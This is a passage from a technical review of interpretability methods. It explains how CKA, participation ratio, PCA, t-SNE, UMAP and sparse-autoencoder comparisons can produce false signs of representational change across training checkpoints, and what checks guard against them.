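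$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and the last two terms take care of the centring. The analyst computes this for $X$ with $Y$, for $X$ with itself and for $Y$ with itself, then divides the first result by the square root of the product of the other two. Unrelated representations now score close to zero, sometimes slightly below it.

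Davari and colleagues reported in 2022 that CKA is also sensitive to outliers. In a small calculation, two unrelated representations with 100 equally active dimensions and 1,000 inputs have a CKA of about 0.09. If one input has an activation ten times as long as the others in both representations, the score rises to about 0.48, and at twenty times the length it rises to about 0.90. Debiasing removes most of this effect, since a lone outlier contributes mainly to the diagonal. But with two such outliers close together in both representations, even the debiased score is about 0.6. Leaving out outsized activations, as Song and colleagues did, guards against this distortion.

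### Calibration and the claim that models converge

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that each input's activation in $X$ is paired with a random input's activation in $Y$, and recompute the score. They repeat this 200 times and take as their threshold $\tau$ the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

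$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right),$$

where $s$ is the original score. If the analyst compares many pairs of layers and reports the best match, the same search has to be part of every shuffle. Otherwise deeper models look more alike just because they offer more pairs to choose from. In simulations with unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, and that calibrating each pair separately did not remove the rise.

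They used the method to re-test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models grow, their representations become more alike, even when one model learns from text and another from images. Part of the evidence was that similarity scores rise with scale. But larger models are usually wider and deeper, which would also raise their scores by chance.

The re-test compared 204 pairs of language and vision models on 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a Procrustes-based score, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall layouts converge. They also found no agreement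 in the distances between neighbours.

The evidence against global convergence is weaker than the evidence for shared neighbours. A correlation of 0.45 still indicates some trend, and the widest models had eight times as many dimensions as inputs. At that ratio, the threshold can be so close to 1 that even a real similarity can barely exceed it. Repeating the analysis with 100,000 inputs would be a better test.

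Calibrating a similarity score by shuffling tests whether two representations have anything in common, and two checkpoints from one training run nearly always do. A calibrated score above zero therefore doesn't show that the representation stayed the same, and a fall in the score doesn't show that the change was abrupt. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which isn't true of tokens from the same document, so the shuffling has to account for how tokens are grouped into documents.

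### Effective dimension and sample size

Measures of effective dimension have a similar bias. The most common one is the participation ratio. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal direction $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Like the entropy-based measure in Li and colleagues' study of pretraining, it equals $k$ when the variance spreads evenly over $k$ directions. When an analyst estimates it from $n$ inputs whose variance really is spread evenly over $d$ directions, the result is about

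$$\frac{nd}{n+d+1}.$$

| Inputs | Estimate when the true value is 4,096 | Estimate when the true value is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 804 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 2,906 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 3,935 | 50 |

The estimated participation ratio can rise with the number of tokens measured, even if the network does not change. This is a particular risk in studies of context length, because longer prompts supply more tokens. If the true ratio is 500 throughout, the estimate over all the tokens so far is 83 at 100 tokens and 333 at 1,000. These figures assume that tokens are independent, which they are not, so the bias in a real prompt would probably be larger. Using the same number of tokens at every context length avoids this false rise.

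Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a more general rule. The reciprocal of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac1n+\frac1q+\frac1{\mathrm{PR}},$$

where $q$ is the number of neurons recorded. The middle term matters in brain research, where an experiment reaches only a few of the neurons. An interpretability researcher usually records every number in a layer and can leave it out. To correct the bias, Chun and colleagues omit the products in which the same input or neuron appears more than once where different ones belong. This is the same remedy as removing the diagonal in CKA. On synthetic data the corrected estimate recovered the known dimension, and on activations from a large language model it did not vary with sample size.

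The two biases are connected. For centred data, the average linear CKA over all possible shuffles equals the geometric mean of the two estimated participation ratios, divided by $n-1$. The chance level therefore depends on how many directions carry the variance, and the layer's width only caps that number. Real activations concentrate their variance, so their chance level is lower than the 0.98 above.

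The chance level can therefore also shift during training, even though the network's width stays fixed. Suppose a researcher compares two checkpoints on 200 inputs. The chance level is about 0.20 if both checkpoints have a true participation ratio of 50, and about 0.43 if both have a ratio of 150. Uncorrected CKA can thus rise as a model trains because its representations have spread over more dimensions, without the checkpoints becoming any more alike.

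*Tracing the complexity profiles* uses intrinsic dimension for its depth curves, which is a different quantity from the participation ratio. Intrinsic dimension is a local measure, the number of directions in which one can move from a point and remain within the data. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 2. If a curve winds through more directions, its participation ratio rises while its intrinsic dimension stays at 1. Two papers that use different measures can therefore report opposite trends in "dimension" without contradicting each other. Chun and colleagues note that the usual local estimators of intrinsic dimension work well with small samples but are often very sensitive to noise.

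### The three geometric phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues call the fall, rise and second fall in effective dimension the "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking" phases. They used two measures. One is the entropy-based effective dimension, which they call RankMe. The other, αReQ, is the exponent $\alpha$ in

$$\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha},$$

which describes how quickly the variance declines from the largest direction to the smallest. A larger $\alpha$ means that fewer directions hold most of the variance, so the two measures should move in opposite directions.

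Li and colleagues report that the two measures agree in each phase. They do not compare numerically when the two curves turn, so the agreement on timing is only approximate. The agreement is also weak confirmation, because both measures come from the same list of variances and an unrepresentative sample of text would affect both.

The controls provide better evidence that the pattern isn't an analysis artifact. Every checkpoint processed 15,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. At a fixed sample size, a larger true dimension generally gives a larger estimate, so small-sample bias can't turn a steady trend into a fall, a rise and another fall. The pattern also persisted when Li and colleagues changed the number of sequences, their length, the dataset and the layer, and it appeared in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

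The study used models released by other groups, so the training could not be repeated with other seeds. Using two model families partly makes up for this, because OLMo-2 and Pythia were trained on different data. The various sizes of Pythia are less independent, because they were all trained on the same data in the same order.

Li and colleagues found a possible cause of the three phases in a simplified network they could analyse mathematically. The network went through all three when some tokens were much more common than others and the representation had fewer dimensions than the vocabulary had tokens. When they removed either condition, the dimension only grew and then levelled off. In the real models, the first phase coincides with the period when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) is increasing. A run with a different learning-rate schedule would show whether the schedule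 determines how long that phase lasts.

This is good evidence that the geometry of these models changes direction during training, but it does not support three sharp transitions. The later phases are long trends, and OLMo-2-7B seems to expand and contract again late in training. A "phase" here is best read as a stretch of training between turning points.

The phases also coincide with changes in behaviour. Li and colleagues found that Pythia's predictions followed the counts of phrases in its training data most closely late in the expansion. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly during the contraction. Across the checkpoints of each Pythia model, the correlation between RankMe and accuracy on science questions was between −0.635 and −0.885. However, two quantities that both drift over training will often correlate, and the published significance tests do not account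 for this. Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

Effective dimension can also fall without the expected change in behaviour. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. Their measure is the logarithm of RankMe divided by the logarithm of the number of dimensions. In ten runs of a small transformer, it fell below about 0.61 an average of 1,020 steps before test accuracy rose. It also fell in simpler networks without attention, but those networks never generalised. The paper's exact figures need checking, because it gives one correlation as −0.248 with a confidence interval of −0.049 to 0.050, which does not contain that value.

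### Rotation between seeds and checkpoints

Two models that differ only in their seed can represent the same information along different directions. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) used nine versions of Pythia-70m to test how much of the difference between such models is rotation. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on one version and applied it to the others. An SAE is a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. McCann measured how well it reconstructed the activations using explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average.

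Without adjustment, the SAE's explained variance was negative through most of the network and as low as −2.11. McCann then used one batch of activations to find the Procrustes rotation between each pair of models. After rotation, the same SAE's explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99.

The rotations were large. If $R$ is the rotation, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is

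$$1-\frac{\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2}{2d},$$

where $I$ is the identity, which leaves every vector in place. McCann measured $\lVert R-I\rVert_F$ at 31.99 on average, with $d=512$, which puts the average cosine at almost exactly zero. A coordinate-by-coordinate comparison would therefore find the models completely unrelated, although much of their geometry matches once they are aligned.

The same thing happens to a lesser extent within one training run. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m model at layer 3. An SAE from one checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the other, and rotation raised this to 0.73. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, so rotation alone would lower the average cosine similarity to about 0.72 if the activations were spread evenly over all directions. A researcher tracking cosine similarity across checkpoints, as in *Crosscoding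 Through Time*, could mistake this drop for a reorganisation. If the axes turn fastest when the learning rate is high, the similarity curve may have a steep section that looks like a transition.

Rotation brought the SAE's explained variance to 0.73, below the 0.907 it had on its own checkpoint, and the remaining gap probably reflects some real change in geometry. This comparison covers a single pair of checkpoints at one layer, and it can't show when the change happened.

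McCann's broader claim, that independently trained models compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates, goes beyond the evidence. In a smaller model trained on bracket sequences, Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations had an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, close to that of rotated activations. High explained variance may therefore mean only that the rotation aligned the directions of greatest variance. When McCann checked whether individual features in Pythia-70m activated on the same tokens, the average correlation after rotation was only 0.25 to 0.44.

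McCann also trained separate SAEs on each model, and their features matched with an average cosine above 0.9 at most layers. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation between the models' axes, which should keep the best matches in 512 dimensions below about 0.2. The SAEs may have matched because they started from the same random values and kept much of that starting pattern. Training them from different starting values would test this.

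### What agreement and disagreement show

An example shows why measures disagree. A large sample of activations has variance spread evenly over 100 directions. An analyst could either rotate the whole cloud at random, or leave it in place and make one direction ten times as large.

| Comparison with the original | Random rotation | One direction ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | about 0 | 0.84 |
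| Similarity after the best rotation, with both clouds the same size | 1 | 0.77 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.20 |
| CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Participation ratio, originally 100 | 100 | 3.9 |
| RankMe, originally 100 | 100 | 20 |

A low cosine with a high CKA is a sign of rotation. A low CKA with a high CCA, given enough inputs, is a sign that some directions have grown or shrunk but a linear classifier can still read the information in them. In the second case, the participation ratio falls to 3.9 although all 100 directions still contain the same information. The two measures of dimension differ by a factor of five because the participation ratio squares the variances, which gives the largest one more weight. Researchers who report a collapse in dimension should therefore state which measure they used and how many directions account for the fall.

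One direction may also grow without changing the model's answers much. OLMo-2-7B did almost as well on science questions with its ten largest directions removed. A drop in CKA or participation ratio that comes mainly from such directions could therefore be a real change in geometry that has no effect on that task.

Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when they have different weaknesses. On centred data, the RV coefficient is identical to linear CKA, so reporting both adds nothing. In the test of the Platonic hypothesis, CKA, Procrustes distance and a variant of CCA all rose with model size before calibration. The trend largely disappeared from all three after calibration, so their agreement had come mostly from a shared bias.

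## What PCA, t-SNE and UMAP can add to the picture

A similarity score reduces a comparison to one number. To see a change, researchers have to plot the representations, reducing thousands of dimensions to two or three. Park and colleagues' word grid, for example, appeared in PCA plots. Two other common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, arrange points so that near neighbours stay near. All three methods fit the plot to the data, so a plot can change because the fit changed rather than because the representations did.

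### PCA on a series of checkpoints

To plot a training run, an analyst represents each checkpoint as a long list of numbers, such as its weights, its outputs or its activations on a fixed set of inputs. PCA treats each checkpoint as a point and finds directions, called components, starting with the one along which the points vary most. A checkpoint's score on a component is its position along that direction. Plotting the first two scores against each other shows the training run as a path.

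When PCA is fitted to the checkpoints of a single run, the scores on different components are uncorrelated across those checkpoints. If the first score rises throughout training, the second must reverse direction at least once, whatever the network did, because two quantities that each move in only one direction are always correlated.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the picture for a process without any turning point. In a random walk, each step is independent of the last. After $s$ and $t$ steps, with $s<t$, the two positions have their first $s$ steps in common. If there are far more dimensions than steps, different steps are almost perpendicular, so the inner product of the two positions is close to $s$, in units of the squared step length. The table of inner products between time points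 therefore contains the smaller of $s$ and $t$ in every cell, with almost no randomness left. PCA computes its score curves from this table after centring it, and for a walk of $n$ steps they are

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),\qquad k=1,2,3,\dots$$

The variance along component $k$ is proportional to $1/k^2$. Since $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots=\pi^2/6$, its share of the total is

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

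or 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three components. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these predictions closely.

The first score moves steadily from one side to the other. The second goes out and comes back, and the third reverses twice. Pairs of scores plotted against each other form Lissajous figures, the curves that two cosine waves trace together. Because $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, plotting the second score against the first gives an exact parabola with its turning point halfway through the walk. The walk ends with the same second score it started with, although by then it is about as far from its start in the full space as it has ever been.

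Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found the same curves in long walks with momentum, and in walks where the noise was stronger in some directions but still covered many. They also added a pull of strength $\alpha$ towards a minimum, as a simple model of training near its end. The walk then behaves as if there were no pull for about $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps, or 500 when $\alpha=0.001$, after which it wanders at a fixed distance from the minimum. The curves stop being smooth only when the recorded walk is much longer than that.

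They compared this with ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. Over 1,500 steps in the middle of training, its path looked almost identical to a random walk, except that the first component carried more variance and the ends of the parabola curled outwards. Both differences are consistent with steady movement in one direction combined with random wandering. The network still reached 71% accuracy, so a network can learn while its path resembles a random walk, and the curves in the plot are not evidence of what it learned.

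The same thing can happen along the depth axis, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream much as a random walk adds a step. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* plots random walks in 5 to 500 dimensions. The path looks erratic in 5 dimensions but directed in 500. The post describes similar curves in plots of activations across layers, which people had interpreted as two real behaviours, one growing with depth and the other peaking in the middle layers.

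### Oscillations and stages that no neuron went through

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem with recordings of brain activity. In 2023 Shinn described "phantom oscillations", wave-shaped components that PCA produces from data containing no oscillation. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain that smoothness over time or space is enough to produce them, as are time-shifted copies of one brief signal. Data that change slowly are nearly always smooth, so very different datasets can have very similar components.

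The effect of shifts is easy to derive. Following *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, suppose neuron $i$ follows a common signal $z(t)$ with strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

Although there is only one signal, the second term makes PCA produce a second component shaped like the signal's rate of change. The paper describes two components in its own recordings as likely artifacts of this kind.

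In a training run, $z$ might be an S-shaped rise that each number in the activation goes through at a slightly different step. The first component then shows the rise. The second shows a bump that peaks midway through the rise and returns to its starting level, which looks like a temporary intermediate stage. If $z$ is a logistic curve of width $w$ and the shifts in timing have a standard deviation of $w/2$, the bump is about an eighth as high as the rise. Plotting individual numbers from the activation would show that none of them rises and then falls.

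### A turning point with independent support

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) had to decide whether such turns in their own plots were real. They trained small two-layer transformers on regression problems. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples generated from a hidden rule, and the model had to predict the next value. Some models trained on a single rule, others on as many as 32,768, and one on an unlimited number.

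A model can solve these problems by using ridge regression, a standard method that works for any rule, or by memorising the rules in its training set. With 16 to 128 rules, the models first approached ridge regression and then moved towards memorisation. Their error on new rules fell and then rose.

For the PCA, Carroll and colleagues recorded each checkpoint's predictions on 512 prompts (8,192 numbers) and fitted one set of components to all 24 runs. In the plot, runs with an intermediate number of rules bent towards ridge regression before turning away. The two plotted components accounted for only 27.5% of the variance. Carroll and colleagues note that such turns are "not *necessarily* caused by meaningful signals", and they accept theirs only because the out-of-distribution loss, the error on prompts with new rules, turned at the same time.

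That is good support, because the loss involves no projection and comes from different prompts. It reached its minimum at about step 2,600 with 16 rules, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128. An artifact of the checkpoint spacing alone would put the turn at the same step in every run. The joint fit also helps, because scores are uncorrelated only over the pooled runs, so an individual run doesn't have to reverse. The runs with very few or very many rules went almost directly to their final solutions. However, Carroll and colleagues used one run for each number of rules, all starting from the same weights. They also analysed predictions, so the plot is evidence about behaviour, not the internal representation.

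Checkpoint spacing affected their plots considerably. Logarithmic spacing gave much the same picture as their mixture of logarithmic and even spacing, but even spacing alone gave a different one. PCA weights every checkpoint equally, so with logarithmic spacing the first 400 of 150,000 steps get about half the weight. The PCA path of a pure random walk of that length turns at step 75,000 with even spacing and near step 33,000 with logarithmic spacing. Researchers should therefore plot the path both ways before dating a turn.

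Dismissing every parabola would also be a mistake, because one may appear when development really does happen in stages. A reply beneath the LessWrong post suggests that, in such cases, the first component tends to track how far the development has progressed, and the second tends to turn at its midpoint. The commenter had only partly proved this and advises caution. If it is right, a turn in the plot may coincide with a real event without being evidence for it.

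### When two components change places

PCA orders its components by variance, so two directions with similar variances can swap places after a tiny change in the data. If the variances along two perpendicular directions go from (5.0, 4.9) to (4.9, 5.0), the first component turns by 90 degrees, even though the covariance matrix changes by 2% in Frobenius norm.

The components can also turn without swapping. If the variances stay at 5.0 and 4.9 and a correlation of just 0.01 appears between the two directions, the first component turns by 22.5 degrees. Sampling error alone is often larger than this. With 1,000 independent inputs, the difference between the two variances has a standard error of about 0.31, three times the difference itself. Reducing the standard error to half the difference would take roughly 40,000 inputs. Refitting PCA at each checkpoint and plotting the angle of the first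 component could therefore show large, sudden turns in a representation that is not changing.

Comparing the plane that both components span avoids the problem. If the columns of $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the first $k$ components from two fits, their overlap is

$$\frac1k\lVert V_1^\top V_2\rVert_F^2,$$

which is 1 when they span the same space and 0 when the spaces are perpendicular. In the swap above, the overlap of the first components is 0 and the overlap of the planes is 1. The cut-off $k$ should fall where the variance drops clearly from one component to the next, or the same trouble reappears at the boundary.

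The cutoff between the second and third components can produce a false transition in a two-dimensional PCA plot. For example, suppose two groups of inputs are centred at −4.8 and +4.8 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The variance along that direction is about 24. If the first two components have variances of 30 and 25, this direction comes third, and the plot shows a single cloud. At the next checkpoint the groups have moved to −5 and +5, which raises the variance to 26 and moves the direction into second place. The plot now shows two clean clusters, although the gap between the centres has grown by only 4% and the groups were already separate at the first checkpoint.

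Structure can also stay in the later components for a whole run. Carroll and colleagues saw a sharp deviation in the 128-rule run when they plotted the second component against the fourth.

### Joint and separate fits

Fitting PCA separately at each checkpoint gives the best two-dimensional view of each, but the axes mean different things in different plots. Their signs are also arbitrary, because a component and its opposite explain the same variance. Software usually fixes the signs with a rule, such as making the largest entry positive, but a small change in the data can change which entry is largest and flip the plot into its mirror image at the next checkpoint.

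To align two fits, the analyst can reverse any component that points away from its earlier version, or find the Procrustes rotation that best matches the two sets of points. Aligning every fit to one fixed reference is better than aligning each to its predecessor, because small errors accumulate along a chain. Alignment can't recover structure that has moved out of the plotted plane, so the overlap between the two fits' planes needs to be reported beside the plot. Alignment also removes any real rotation within the plane, which matters if the claim is that the representation rotated.

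A joint fit gives all checkpoints the same axes, but the checkpoints with the most variance largely determine them. If activations become three times as long during training, the late ones have nine times the variance. The early ones then look like a small blob that seems to unfold into a pattern. Rescaling each checkpoint to the same total variance prevents this. If the whole cloud of activations moves during training, the first joint component may describe little except that movement, so a claim about the cloud's shape calls for centring each checkpoint separately.

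Some analysts fit the PCA axes at the final checkpoint and project the earlier ones onto them. This favours the conclusion that structure emerged late, because an early checkpoint may have just as much structure along other directions, which the plot would leave out. A quick test is to fit the axes at an early checkpoint and project the later ones onto them. If structure now seems to dissolve during training, the representation has changed its directions, and neither plot shows that it became more organised.

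### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

PCA draws a flat shadow of the data. t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) instead looks for positions on the page that reproduce who is close to whom. For each point $x_i$ it turns distances into neighbour probabilities,

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{m\ne i}e^{-\lVert x_i-x_m\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The method adjusts $\sigma_i$ until each point has the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, the perplexity, commonly somewhere between 5 and 50. t-SNE then averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$, defines similar probabilities $q_{ij}$ for positions on the page with a curve that falls off more slowly, and moves the points to reduce

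$$\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Separating true neighbours makes this sum much larger, but the exact distance between points that were never neighbours barely affects it. With $\sigma_i=1$, a point at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.61 before normalisation. At distance 5 the weight is about four in a million, and at distance 50 it is effectively zero. The picture therefore contains almost no information about whether a gap was 5 or 50. Because $\sigma_i$ adapts to each point's surroundings, dense and sparse groups also appear at similar sizes, and doubling every activation doesn't change the picture.

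Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP) links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. The nearest neighbour gets a full-strength link however far away it is. UMAP then arranges the points by pulling linked ones together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. The minimum distance setting controls how tightly points can pack, so tight clusters in the plot partly reflect that setting. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP gives the axes any meaning.

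Neighbourhood size affects which points appear as a group. If a real group has 20 members and the analyst sets the neighbourhood size to 50, most of each point's neighbours will come from outside the group, and groups may merge. With a size of two or three, the layout can break even a featureless cloud into clumps. Neighbourhood size also makes gradual merging look abrupt. When two groups approach each other steadily during training, the plot shows them apart until the gap is comparable to the spacing between neighbours, then joins them within a short interval.

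t-SNE and UMAP both move points step by step from a starting layout and can end in different arrangements. With random starts, a new seed may put the same clusters in different places or split one of them. Many programs now start t-SNE from a PCA plot, which makes the results more repeatable. Agreement between seeds then partly reflects the shared start, so the analyst has to vary the starting layout as well.

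Refitting at every checkpoint adds all of this variation to the series, so a cluster that moves from left to right between two pictures may not have moved in the original data. Starting each layout from the previous one keeps the pictures steady, but it can also hold clusters in outdated positions until they suddenly shift. Fitting all checkpoints in one layout can make steady drift look like sudden change. If the whole cloud drifts between checkpoints by more than the distance between neighbours, most of a point's neighbours come from its own checkpoint. Ten checkpoints of steady drift can then form ten separate islands, with nine apparent transitions between them.

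### Checks on a projected transition

The easiest check is to refit the projection with other seeds, starting layouts, neighbourhood sizes and checkpoint spacings. For PCA, the check also includes drawing fresh samples of inputs and plotting later components. The analyst should choose the range of settings beforehand and show all the results, because an analyst who searches for a clear picture will usually find one. If a transition moves to a different training step when the settings change, its timing is unreliable, even if something did happen.

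The next step is to use a second method with different weaknesses. PCA mostly preserves large distances and t-SNE mostly preserves neighbours, so a gap that appears in both is better supported than a gap that appears in only one. Agreement between t-SNE and UMAP is weaker evidence because both start from nearest neighbours. Classical multidimensional scaling, another common way to plot distances, gives the same picture as PCA when it uses straight-line distances, so agreement between those two adds no evidence.

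If the picture shows a path, the analyst should compare it with smooth random trajectories. One way to make them is to take the displacement between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and subtract the average displacement per training step. The analyst then reverses the sign of each remainder at random, restores the average and adds the resulting displacements up into a new path. This keeps the overall drift, the checkpoint spacing and roughly the size of each step, but removes any consistent turn. If neighbouring displacements are correlated, as they are with momentum, the analyst should reverse the signs in blocks. After running a thousand such paths through the same projection, the analyst can count how many turn as sharply as the real run, or at the same point.

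The permutation test proposed in another reply to the LessWrong post makes the wrong comparison for a path. It compares the variances of the components with those from data shuffled to break its correlations. Shuffling each column separately destroys the path's smoothness, so an ordinary random walk would appear highly structured, while shuffling whole checkpoints leaves the components unchanged.

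The last check is to measure the claimed structure in the original space. Carroll and colleagues did this by computing the distance from each model's predictions to those of ridge regression and the memorising solution, using all the predictions without projecting them. If a path seems to double back, the analyst can compute the local cosine at the turn from the full vectors. It is near +1 only if the path really reversed.

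Clusters need more care, because dividing any cloud of points in two produces groups that look different. Cutting a single bell curve at its centre gives two halves whose averages differ by 2.6 times the standard deviation within each half, although there is no gap between them. A better test is to find the two group centres using one set of inputs, project new inputs onto the line between them, and look for a dip in density in the middle. If the dip is already there before the supposed transition, the clusters existed before the plot showed them.

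## Changes in probes and learned features

Similarity scores and plots describe a whole set of activations. Researchers also track single directions that seem to have a meaning, such as a direction for refusing a request or for true statements, and may report a transition when one appears, disappears or reverses. They have to learn these directions from data, either with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), as McCann did, or with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Learning them twice can give different directions even if the network hasn't changed.

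### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

An SAE computes a list of feature strengths $z$ from an activation $h$, then a reconstruction $\hat h$ from that list:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative or weak values to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that $\hat h$ is close to $h$ while few features are active. ReLU versions set negative strengths to zero and add an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the strengths, to the reconstruction error. TopK versions keep the $k$ largest strengths for each token and set the rest to zero.

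The order of the features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 12 in another. To compare two dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7, both times. This threshold is fairly generous, since it allows directions about 45 degrees apart, though unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions almost never come that close.

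### Twin dictionaries on one network

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the seed. Two SAEs trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Two trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

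Feature overlap fell with larger dictionaries or more active features, and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries overlapped more than TopK dictionaries, even with the same number of active features. This helps explain why earlier studies, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2, found that over 90% of features were shared.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the difference on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 16,384 features. For each feature, they estimated the probability that an SAE trained with a new seed would contain a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

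| SAE version | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU version is the most reproducible but reconstructs the activations least accurately. These percentages are not comparable with the 30% for Llama, because Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder directions to match and because many features fall between their two categories.

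### Comparing dictionaries from two checkpoints

If a researcher trains one dictionary at each of two checkpoints and 70% of the features have no match, that figure is not evidence that the model changed. The twin dictionaries on Llama also left 70% of features unmatched, even though the network was the same for both.

A fair comparison needs at least two dictionaries per checkpoint, so that the researcher can compare the overlap between checkpoints with the overlap within each. If dictionaries from the same checkpoint share 30% of their features and dictionaries from different checkpoints share 28%, there is little difference between the checkpoints to explain. If the second figure is only 10%, the features probably changed.

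The researcher has to measure the overlap between twins at both checkpoints, because it varies between networks and between layers. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% at layer 4 to 3.1% at layer 10. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features were stable. The overlap between successive checkpoints could therefore rise early in training because the dictionaries are becoming more reproducible, even if the network is changing as fast as before.

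Using the same seed everywhere creates the opposite problem, since features may match only because their SAEs started out alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depended on the shared seed. Similarly, starting each checkpoint's dictionary from the previous one makes features easier to follow, but may preserve old directions that a fresh dictionary would not contain.

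A convincing description of a feature doesn't show that the feature is new. One of the unmatched features on Pythia responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test, although the cosine similarity between the feature and its counterpart in the twin dictionary was only 0.10. A researcher who found this feature at a late checkpoint but not at an early one might conclude that the model had learned something about legal citations in between.

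### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues also studied what the unstable features do, using 96 TopK dictionaries that differed only in their seed. They switched off groups of features and put the resulting reconstruction back into GPT-2. Unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones.

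Many unstable features respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Most of the new features counted at a checkpoint could therefore be spelling features that barely affect the output.

Although individual unstable features rarely reappear, together they occupy a similar region in every dictionary. The effective dimension of the unstable features' directions was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 activation dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the main directions of the unstable set from one seed accounted for the unstable set from another seed almost as well as that set's own main directions did.

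To see how this could happen, they built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs could describe the plane in many roughly equivalent ways, and the seed determined which one they learned.

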